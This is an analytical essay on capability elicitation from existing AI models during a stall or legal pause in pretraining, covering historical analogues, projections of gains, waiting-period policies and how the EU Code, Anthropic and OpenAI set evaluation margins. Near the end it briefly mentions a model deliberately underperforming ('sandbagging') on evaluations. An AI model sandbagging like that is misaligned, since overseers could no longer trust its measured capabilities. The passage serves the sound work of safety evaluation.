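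ResNet-50 is usually tested on ImageNet, where a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. With a standard early training recipe, it got about 76% right. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou trained the same network design using six years of improvements in training methods, including better ways to distort the training images and a much longer schedule, and reached 80.4%. In *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent* (2021), Beyer, Zhai and colleagues got 82.8% by training ResNet-50 to imitate a larger network for thousands of passes through the data.

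A rise from 76% to 80.4% is useful because it removes almost a fifth of the errors. But the best new models had reached about 90% by then, some with the help of more training images.

BERT improved faster. Nine months after its release, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) reported in *RoBERTa* that Google had stopped training it much too early. The large version of BERT scored 81.8 on SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about a passage. Training the same design on the same text, but with better settings and about three times as many passages (counting repeats), raised the score to 87.3. Using ten times as much text and training for longer still raised it to 89.4. The improved model matched or beat every model published since BERT, so for a while researchers had been crediting new designs with gains they could have got from the old one.

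None of these are pure cases of elicitation, because each involved retraining the network from scratch. In current AI, the equivalent of what Liu and colleagues did would be building a better base model with an old design. Developers would not be allowed to do this during a halt to pretraining. They could do it during a technical stall, but the better base models would end the stall.

Smaller results left the original weights in place. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, noticed that objects look larger to a network in training than in testing because of the way programs crop the images. Testing ResNet-50 on larger images raised its score by more than a point, though each image took more computation. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks,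 changing only the random numbers that set the new layer's starting values and the order of the examples. The best runs did substantially better than previously published results. Some of that gain was luck, because the best runs were chosen on the same data used to score them, but users of a very popular model had mostly missed this simple trick for over a year.

Through long study, researchers therefore found mostly moderate improvements in both models, but no jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3. Today's models may have more room for improvement, since ResNet-50 did one narrow job while a language model can use tools, write programs and reason at length. Scher's claim that researchers fully elicited the two older models is also an impression, and nobody has an upper bound on those models' capabilities either.

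### Looking for sudden surges

The most systematic search for historical surges found almost none. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of costs and production with 135 entries and from 21 case studies of possible sudden jumps. It looked for a steady trend, followed by a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the trend because some important input had kept improving.

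The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers first put jet engines into record-breaking cars. Records then rose very quickly for two years but stalled again just short of the old trend. Few people were trying to break the record, and the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. With more at stake, somebody would probably have used a jet engine sooner.

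This search was about what happens after a pause ends, which matters for predicting how AI would catch up after a halt, but elicitation happens during the pause. AI Impacts also excluded pauses with technical causes, and a plateau in base models might well have one.

The graph for optical fibre, one of the cases set aside, matched the pattern better than any other in the search. Fibre capacity rose steadily, levelled off, then rose sharply back to its earlier trend. AI Impacts explains that the move from the third generation of the technology to the fourth needed three changes to work together, while most earlier moves had needed one. An important part of the fourth generation was sending many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own signal. Engineers had known about this technique for years, but each colour needed its own expensive electronics at every relay station until amplifiers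 that could boost all the colours at once became available. Capacity then doubled about every six months for most of the 1990s, and companies could use much of the new equipment on cable they had already laid.

This is the strongest historical example of a sudden release from something already in place. It also fits one reader's argument, made in reply to AI Impacts, that the slowest step limits progress. On this view, almost every technology has a surplus of something, which has no effect until somebody solves the last problem and then all becomes useful at once. The steam engine, for example, existed as a toy in antiquity but became useful only when metalworking, physics and demand had caught up. AI Impacts replied that the S-shaped curves come mainly from how performance responds to a new design, with small gains at first, large ones in the middle and small ones again as the design matures.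 Particle accelerators fit that description, since each burst of progress followed a new kind of machine.

The argument about the slowest step implies that elicitation is hard to forecast. Language models may have a surplus of knowledge that people can't use because the models have poor judgement on long tasks. If so, years of better prompts and tools would produce little, and then one training method might make much of that knowledge usable. Reasoning training seems to be a small example of this. But knowing that a surplus exists wouldn't tell us when it will become usable, just as nobody in 1985 could have predicted from a graph when the optical amplifier would arrive.

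A discussion of the search, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, produced one more candidate. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 nearly stopped battleship building. After the treaty system ended in 1936, the American fleet grew enormously, and by one commenter's count its strength in aircraft carriers rose more than eightfold during the Second World War. A reply, apparently from the search's author, rejected the example because the available tonnage figures contain errors as large as a factor of ten, and because a navy's size depends mostly on how much its government wants to spend, and the United States built carriers because it was at war.

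The treaty years themselves may be more relevant to elicitation, because a legal limit on one input gave every party a reason to improve whatever the limit did not cover. American designers got more performance out of each permitted ton, the British used a loophole, the Italians misreported the weight of their ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty.

Other plateaus led to no surge. The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and airliners today cruise at about the same speed. Apart from Concorde, which never recovered its costs, airlines stopped buying faster planes because fuel and noise made them too expensive. Engineers worked on efficiency instead. *Fuel Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (International Council on Clean Transportation, 2015) found that the average fuel use of new aircraft fell by about 45% between 1968 and 2014, or 1.3% a year. Nuclear power did worse,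 as construction costs that had been falling in the 1960s rose sharply under tighter safety rules. AI Impacts notes that even advocates of nuclear power expect looser rules to cut costs by a factor of only about ten, whereas extending the old trend to the present would imply a factor of a million.

### How far to trust the examples

Almost everyone who writes about this subject, on either side, chooses cases whose outcomes they already know. Computer chips come up constantly because engineers kept finding ways around each obstacle. A technology that levelled off and stayed there, like the airliner, gives people less to write about. Cases chosen this way can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

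AI Impacts did better by searching collections that other people, or its own earlier projects, had put together for another purpose. But the strength of its evidence depends on how many of its several hundred technologies had a real pause with an outside cause, and it doesn't give that number. If there were ten, and large surges follow one pause in five, the search would still have found no surges about 11% of the time. The search is therefore good evidence that surges are not the usual result, but weak evidence that they never happen.

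In the better-documented cases, people kept improving a stalled technology for a decade or more. The gains often added up to a large improvement, but they usually came at about the old pace or more slowly, and at rising cost. Optical fibre is the main exception, and its surge depended on a new invention. Judging by history alone, a stall in AI would probably bring steady gains from old models, with a small chance of a jump. History is a weaker guide to the size of that chance, because elicitation needs mostly software and AI can do part of the work, whereas chipmakers and telephone companies had to build new equipment.

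## Projecting capability after base-model progress stops

Forecasting what AI could do during a stall requires first identifying why base models stopped improving, because the cause determines which kinds of elicitation developers can still use and how many people and chips they have for it.

### A technical plateau

If better pretraining stopped producing better models, developers could still use every kind of elicitation. They could use the chips meant for the next pretraining run for reinforcement learning or for serving customers.

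It is less clear how much effort would move. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how an AI company might divide its computing power, with 64% going to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. The 64% covers training, experiments, data preparation and the AI tools that researchers use, so the pretraining run may be a modest part of it.

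Researchers may be hard to reassign too. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether a laboratory barred from larger training runs would make faster progress on algorithms instead. Its author doubts that researchers could switch so easily, and asks why a laboratory able to make more algorithmic progress wasn't already doing so. One possible answer is that models are replaced too quickly, but this explains less at the leading laboratories, which reuse many of their methods on the next model.

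### Legal limits on training

What a legal limit leaves open depends on what it restricts. One 2026 account of data-centre moratoriums divides an AI system's capability into six layers:

1. pretraining
2. post-training
3. the computation spent on each answer
4. the scaffold
5. the context, meaning the prompts, instructions and facts the model sees
6. the surrounding world, such as databases and services redesigned for AI agents

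A moratorium on new data centres would constrain the first three layers but barely affect the others, which consist mostly of text files, short programs and ideas. According to the account, these other layers have substantial room for improvement. For example, early evidence suggests that instruction files written by people raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points.

The author also has doubts. The biggest gains from these techniques probably come first, so the total improvement might be two- or threefold, not tenfold. Testing a new scaffold uses computing power, which a moratorium would make scarcer. Teams of cooperating agents may not work well until models get smarter, and the author's own attempts to set them up were quite chaotic.

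A "twofold" improvement is hard to interpret without a unit. If the unit is the length of task a model can complete, and that length doubles every four months, as METR once estimated, then a two- to threefold improvement equals 4 to 6 months of normal progress, and a tenfold improvement equals 13 months.

A moratorium on construction wouldn't stop training at first, either. The author expected companies to already have enough chips to train and run another generation of models. They could also continue reinforcement learning on those chips, so base models would keep improving for a while, though more slowly.

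Other proposals limit what companies do with their chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government could begin with a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to run models for customers, which would stop reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A later stage might reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, leaving 5% for everything else.

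Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid AI-driven progress) by a year. They count any use that makes models more capable as capability research, so elicitation inside the company would fall under the cap. Serving customers counts only if the company feeds the results back into its models. Customers could therefore keep searching for better scaffolds, and the cap would leave more chips available for them. Many customers could afford such a search. The one that gained 9 points on GAIA2 with Opus 4.6 cost about $570 for the edits, plus the cost of the trial runs.

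Larsen and Dean argue that any real slowdown has to reduce an input to AI development, such as computing power or labour, or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. A law can do that to a few large companies, but no liberal democracy could easily stop millions of customers from writing better instructions. This is the main difficulty for anyone who thinks a halt must cover every source of progress. How much it matters depends on what those customers can achieve. If scaffolds and context add only 4 to 6 months of progress, a halt that misses them would still prevent most of the progress that several years of new base models would bring.

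### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The delay is much less than a halt, and Amodei's essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

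Anthropic could still use every kind of elicitation on its existing models during the delay. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects focused on alignment. Some of them were presumably well suited to getting more capability out of the current models. The delay may therefore have moved some staff away from elicitation, unlike a technical plateau, which would push staff towards it.

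It is harder to track how the chips are used. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining something and would use the time and computing power for post-training, as it might have done anyway. That is possible, since Anthropic reportedly had an unreleased model in November that was clearly better than its best public one. Another commenter expected an employee to expose any pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how companies use their chips, which would be a more reliable check.

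### A simple projection

Developers tend to try their most promising ideas first, so the gains from any one base model should shrink as they use up its reserve. Suppose that they always draw out what remains at the same proportional rate. The total gain after t months is then

G(t) = G∞(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where G∞ is the whole reserve and τ is the time it takes to draw out about 63% of it. If G and G∞ are in months of normal progress, it is easy to compare a stall with what would have happened without one.

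If the reserve equals 12 months of normal progress and τ is 12 months, developers would gain 4.7 months of progress in the first six months and a total of 10.4 months in the first two years. Doubling the reserve doubles both gains, and doubling τ slows them.

| Reserve (months of normal progress) | τ (months) | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4.7 | 10.4 |
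| 24 | 12 | 9.4 | 20.8 |
| 12 | 24 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| 24 | 24 | 5.3 | 15.2 |

Existing measurements constrain the starting speed, G∞/τ, better than they constrain G∞ or τ alone. In Ivanov's data, gains outside pretraining made up about half of all progress. If developers kept working at that pace after base models stopped improving, capability would at first grow at about half its normal speed, as in the third row.

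The first and last rows start at the normal speed, so they require developers to elicit capability twice as fast as before. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that about 3.5 times as much computing power might make a laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast, because research doesn't divide perfectly into parallel work. Doubling the speed of elicitation would therefore take nearly four times the computing power. A company that had been spending a quarter of its capability research budget on elicitation could manage this by moving the rest over, but it would then have to stop looking for a better base model.

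In the second row, progress starts at twice the normal speed. That is faster than even OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o3, which made about 16 months of progress in 11 months and depended on the discovery of reasoning training.

The size of the reserve is mostly a guess. GPT-4o's 16-month gain came from reasoning training, which today's models have already had. One of Alfour's critics estimated that spending more on each task would add 6 to 12 months, and Naam's comparison gave a loose upper bound of about 20 months for messy tasks. A reserve of 12 months is within the range of these figures but doesn't follow from any of them.

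People watching the first months of a stall could easily mistake a small reserve for a large one. The first and last rows start at the same speed and differ by only 0.6 months' worth of progress after half a year, which would be hard to detect with current benchmarks. After two years, they differ by almost five months' worth.

The formula also treats the reserve and τ as constants. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* similarly assumes that developers use up a constant fraction of the remaining possible improvement in investment, hardware and software in each period. But it makes the basic rate a hundred times faster once AI can do most cognitive work, a figure it acknowledges is arbitrary. If current models could do much of the elicitation themselves, τ would fall during a stall too.

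The reserve could also grow if researchers found a new elicitation method, which would raise G∞. A reader of the backfire model made a similar objection about the pool for investment, which keeps expanding because the world spends more on AI chips every year. If researchers had a 20% chance each year of finding a method as important as reasoning training, they would have a 36% chance of finding at least one in two years. The smooth curve would still be the most likely outcome, but a planner who relied on it would be wrong more than a third of the time.

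### Modelling short delays and waiting periods

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay and found that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay applies to one pretraining run and doesn't stop research, so the January run can presumably use whatever Anthropic learns in the meantime.

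The group expects more from a waiting period, during which a company is not allowed to use a new frontier model to research more capable successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests the law require 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence (ASI) using the AI Futures Project's latest model, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's.

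| Policy | Milestone | Median or estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
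| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Critics still consider 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude follow the takeoff of self-improvement, the waits would total only 84 days.

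Gould and Bostock explain that a wait delays research fairly little because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Eliciting more from that model could reduce the delay further. Suppose the new model is 3.5 months ahead and developers improve the old one along the curve in the first row of the projection. By the end of a 60-day wait, they would have gained 1.8 months of progress, or about half of the new model's lead. If the simulation holds the old model's usefulness fixed during the wait, it overestimates the delay, unless the extra elicitation takes researchers away from more valuable work.

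The estimates are single totals, which don't separate the effect of new base models from that of elicitation, meaning better ways to use old ones. A simulation that only counts elicitation as part of general research could let research improve an old model forever. A modeller could check how a simulation handles elicitation by removing all new base models from it. If capability stops rising at once, the simulation doesn't include elicitation. If capability rises indefinitely without slowing down, the simulation includes elicitation but doesn't limit how much unelicited capability the old models have.

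*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a laboratory divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research does not change the dates of new capabilities, which implies that customers do no elicitation that affects those dates. This simplification is reasonable while laboratories do most of the elicitation, but it would fit poorly under a law that gave customers 70% of the chips.

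The details of a waiting period also determine how much elicitation it allows. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a design in which a company files a fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor and then may use that version only for safety testing until the wait ends. The company may keep training the same weights and could spend the whole wait on reinforcement learning, but each improved version would need its own filing and wait.

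Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer version in which companies may use, for AI research, only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A rule based on age would rule out recent fine-tuning but not new scaffolds. Suppose scaffolds and context can add six months of progress in total and τ is 12 months. Nine months of work on them would then add about three months of progress, so the old model would be about six months behind the frontier instead of nine.

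*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes an alternative that limits companies to AIs no more capable than those they trained some months ago. This limit could also cover gains from scaffolds if evaluators test each model in the best scaffold available. The paper slightly favours caps on research compute over either kind of lag. It favours combining a cap with a lag if that is politically feasible, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more effect later.

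### Effects on companies and society

Leading developers might welcome slower progress at the frontier. Thompson thinks Anthropic's concern about safety is sincere, but points out that a slowdown would also give leading laboratories time to reduce several overhangs that fast progress has created, including one in capability. This fits the earlier investment calculation, in which a scaffold is worth much more when no new model is due. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals before it can benefit. Anthropic's delay is also weak evidence for his view, because the company moved some of its reinforcement learning staff to other work.

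Ethan Mollick argues that models are already capable enough to bring about large social change. If he is right, much of that change would still come even if nobody improved the models further. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. These views are compatible, since a model can be good enough for a job years before a company reorganises the job around it. The Decoder reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also thinks companies may be slow to introduce models for "human reasons", such as slow purchasing procedures and unclear uses, even if the models keep improving.

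If adoption by organisations is the slowest step, a two-year stall in base-model progress might hardly show in economic statistics, because companies would still be learning to use the models they had. OpenAI's finding that many active business users had never tried the data analysis or reasoning features supports this. But economy-wide averages would miss fast adopters, such as lone programmers and criminals, who can use a new scaffold on the day it appears.

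### When new base models return

After a stall, capability might jump back to its old trend, or it might resume growing at the old rate from where it stopped. AI Impacts expects something in between. If a training run the size of GPT-4's, attempted in 2018, would have produced a much weaker model than GPT-4, then a larger budget can't fully replace years of research.

Suppose a stall in base-model progress lasts two years, and developers gain 10.4 months' worth of progress from old models in that time. Capability would then be 13.6 months behind the old trend. It would stay that far behind if progress resumed at its old rate. If developers made up half of the lost ground, the lag would shrink to 6.8 months.

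Some inputs to new base models, such as chips, would keep improving during a stall, and researchers could keep developing algorithms unless the law stopped their experiments. Annawang argues against delaying training because unused improvements in algorithms would build up. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic, a loss of 2 or 3 days from a 42-day delay, assumes that about 94% of the time is recovered. But that estimate covers a single short delay during which research continued, so it is a poor guide to a halt lasting years.

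AI Impacts gives several reasons why a longer halt would leave a lasting lag. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better AI also brings in revenue, attracts investment and researchers, and speeds up research. A halt reduces all of these benefits, although successful elicitation would preserve some of the revenue and some of the research speedup.

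Elicitation could also make the first new base model look disappointing. Suppose 62% of those 10.4 months of gains carries over to the new model, the same share as for the GAIA2 scaffold. Switching would lose 4 months of gains, so the new base model would have to be more than 4 months better than the old one to be an immediate improvement. If only 25% carried over, it would have to be almost 8 months better. Developers could recover much of the loss by repeating their training on the new model, so capability might look flat for a few months and then rise quickly.

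Some people worry that a pause would make later progress dangerously fast. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that AI starts to accelerate its own development once investment, hardware and software together reach a certain level. If software research pauses while spending and hardware keep growing, AI reaches that level with more software improvements still to be made, and then makes them quickly. On this argument, working on scaffolds early would be safer than leaving those improvements for later. The model took 33 hours of work and leaves out the extra time for safety research that a later acceleration would allow. It therefore describes a way a pause could backfire but gives little idea how likely that is.

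A surge also requires the limit to end suddenly. According to AI Impacts, this could happen if, for example, a law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting progress and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, and that adjusting the speed of development as conditions change is more promising. AI Impacts similarly suggests raising a ceiling on training gradually. Developers who could see the ceiling rising would also have less reason to start long projects on old models.

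## Allowing for the gap in a risk assessment

When a developer assesses a new model before release, it uses the methods available at the time. Other people may then improve the model for years. Reasoning training, for example, reached the public months after GPT-4o's release. The assessment therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but the safety of the release depends on what users and attackers later get the model to do.

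Assessors can work harder to elicit dangerous abilities before release, leave a margin between the measured score and the level they consider dangerous, or test the model again later. Doing more of one reduces the need for the others. A company that never retests a model has to allow for all the progress other people later make in eliciting its abilities, but retesting every three months reduces that to three months of progress.

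### What the EU and the developers require

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its binding AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

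Companies that sign the Code must test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". This may require them to fine-tune the model and adjust its prompts, scaffold, tools and the amount of computation it uses per answer. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users are likely to have.

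The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for "under-elicitation of model evaluations", improvements in capability after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't say how large the margin must be, only that it must be "appropriate" and that the company must explain it in a report to the AI Office.

"State of the art" is hard to define when the best methods are secret, as reasoning training probably was before September 2024. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on a minimum set of methods, though companies may not want to share their best ones.

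Martino Lena objects that companies don't have to disclose some important decisions as choices, such as when to stop testing, even though stopping early lowers a model's score. Signatories do have to tell the AI Office how they elicited each model and keep a record of "key decisions" that the Office can request, but it has to know what to ask for. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research institute GovAI, likewise finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare.

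Anthropic's 2023 policy included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between its models and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally what further research would add. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk but sets no figure.

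Anthropic's objection to fixed figures was reasonable. Ord estimates that 1% of pretraining compute might have been enough for the first round of reasoning training, but only evaluators who already knew the method could have used it that way. Still, an outsider with access to a company's accounts can check whether it used 1% of its compute, while "significant effort" is too vague to check.

The consequences of a high score have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following all of them if other companies don't. A score near a threshold therefore mainly affects what Anthropic has to argue in its reports, so the size of the margin matters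 less than it did.

Anthropic does look ahead on one threshold, where it will consider AI research dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that AI plausibly explains. When forming that expectation, Anthropic can allow for unelicited capability, which test scores don't measure.

OpenAI's position is closest to Scher's. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had already adopted the lower-bound principle in its earlier Preparedness Framework. That earlier framework also provides for automated tests that need few resources and more rigorous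 tests that are run less often.

One of OpenAI's assessments soon proved too low. The company had said its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, reports that after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, the company believed Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) had reported in August that the company was already revising the Preparedness Framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

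METR (2025) has published an example of the framework that companies must write under the Code. It follows the Code closely, even repeating the phrase "appropriate safety margins".

Companies' reports of their testing are more specific than their promises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the methods reported for one model from each of eight developers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking challenges. Anthropic allowed five attempts at long virology questions when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its biological and chemical tests also included a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse requests.

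Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in hacking tests. In tests of machine-learning research, it gave the model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both add up to about 32 hours, so comparing them shows how best to divide that time but not what the model would achieve with more.

Helpful-only versions are the only example of further training on the list. Removing refusals keeps a model from scoring low by refusing to answer, but it doesn't teach the model to do the task better, as an attacker's fine-tuning might. The list has no entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though these companies may have elicited their models without reporting it.

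### What triggers another test

Most new assessments follow the release of a new model. Better methods for an existing model and the passage of time can also trigger an assessment, and the table compares all three triggers. "Effective compute" is training compute adjusted for more efficient training methods.

| Policy | New model | Better methods | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Samwald and colleagues | Full assessment before release | New assessment if, for example, more training, new tools, more computation per answer or better evaluation methods materially undermine the old conclusion | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
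| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute | After six months of accumulated post-training improvements | No separate rule |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Only if a model in internal use seems to pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Report every three to six months on all public models |

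OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires, so the first row is also relevant to OpenAI.

The EU's six-month rule may rarely apply while companies release models quickly. It covers only a company's most capable models, and the company can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI has recently released its main models about 65 days apart, so a model could stop being among its most capable before the first update was due. If outsiders then found a much better scaffold for that model, the company would have to reassess it only if the company had reasonable grounds to think its earlier conclusion no longer held.

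If releases stalled, the same models would stay at the top, and the six-month rule would keep applying to them. But a company can skip the update if a model's capabilities and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed. The Code counts new tools and more computation per answer as changes. It is less clear about a scaffold that somebody else builds, and a company could argue that a model whose weights haven't changed is the same model. The AI Office could settle this by stating that a better public scaffold counts as a change.

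Under Anthropic's current policy, its regular reports cover every model it offers to the public, so old models don't drop out. However, a report only has to present the evidence and may analyse similar models together. Anthropic could therefore meet the deadline without trying any new scaffolds on an old model.

The Code also lets a company skip outside testing of a new model if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher on simple benchmarks than a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that went on the market before the Code existed. If evaluators elicited the reference model's abilities poorly, nobody knows whether it is safe, and the new model may have the same hidden abilities. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or assess the new model fully.

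### From a test score to a margin

Assessors should first decide whose efforts they need to match. For protecting model weights from theft, the Code describes a group of about ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Evaluators can use descriptions like these to set a budget.

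Evaluators may find it difficult to match such a group in the time available. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Five evaluators working for that long put in about five person-months of labour, while ten attackers working for four months put in 40. Evaluators may know the model better and have more compute, which would make up for some of the difference.

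Next, evaluators should test the model in several scaffolds, since any single one may suit it badly. They should also take a version that doesn't refuse requests and fine-tune it on tasks like those in the test, keeping the final test tasks out of the training data. GovAI notes that evaluators have paid less consistent attention to programmes for trusted users. These users may face fewer safeguards, so evaluators should also test what the model can do with the access these users get.

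The number of attempts to count depends on whether the attacker could recognise a success. A hacker knows when he has broken into a computer, so a hacking task can reasonably count as solved if any of 12 attempts works. Someone with five different answers to a virology question may not know which is right, so the single-attempt score is more realistic and the five-attempt score is a cautious upper estimate.

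All of this deals with weak elicitation, where evaluators fail to bring out an ability. A model that deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", may keep failing in every scaffold, so evaluators have to check for sandbagging separately.

Then they should plot the score against the effort. Suppose a company uses a hacking test with 400 tasks and treats a score of 60% as dangerous. Its evaluators get these results (all the numbers are invented):

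| Spent on elicitation | Score | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 30% | −0.85 | |
| $20,000 | 37% | −0.53 | 0.32 |
| $200,000 | 42% | −0.32 | 0.21 |

The third column is ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale Gundlach and colleagues used for benchmark scores. If the rise stays at 0.21, spending $2 million would give a score of about 47%. If the rise keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in spending, $2 million would give about 45%, and the curve would eventually level off at about 52%. Three points are too few to choose between these forecasts, and both cover only the methods the evaluators already use.

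Assessors can use past gains to estimate how much new methods might add. For example, an automated search by Park and colleagues raised Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 40% to 50%, which multiplied its odds of success by 1.5, from 0.667 to 1. The model in the example scores 42%, so its odds are 0.42/0.58, or 0.724. One gain of the same size would raise its odds to 1.086, a score of about 52%. A second would raise them to 1.629, a score of about 62%, which is past the threshold.

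Adding ten points each time would give the same answer here. But it would be misleading elsewhere on the scale, because the same gain in log-odds raises a score of 5% to only 7% and a score of 90% to only 93%.

A second gain as large as the first is far from certain, since in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, searches that started from good scaffolds often produced little improvement. But the 18-point difference between two scaffolds for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2 is about twice the first gain. If the evaluators had chosen a scaffold as bad as the worse of those two, replacing it could take the model past 60% by itself.

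They can now set the margin. For a measured score p and a dangerous score q, the company can consider the model below the threshold if

ln(p/(1 − p)) + s + b + g·t < ln(q/(1 − q))

where s allows for luck in the test, b is what the attacker's larger budget would add with known methods, g is what new methods add in a year, and t is the number of years until the next test. With 400 independent tasks, the standard error in log-odds is about 0.10, and allowing for a result at the edge of a one-sided 95% range makes s about 0.17. If the attacker has $2 million, b is up to 0.21. Suppose that g is 0.41, equal to one of the gains above.

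The dangerous score of 60% has log-odds of 0.41. If the next test is a year away, the left side is 0.46, equivalent to a score of 61%, so the company can't rule out that the model will become dangerous by then. If the next test is six months away, the left side is 0.26, or 56%. The two sides become equal after a little over ten months. If the company allows two months to run the new test and strengthen any safeguards, it should begin the test no later than eight months after release.

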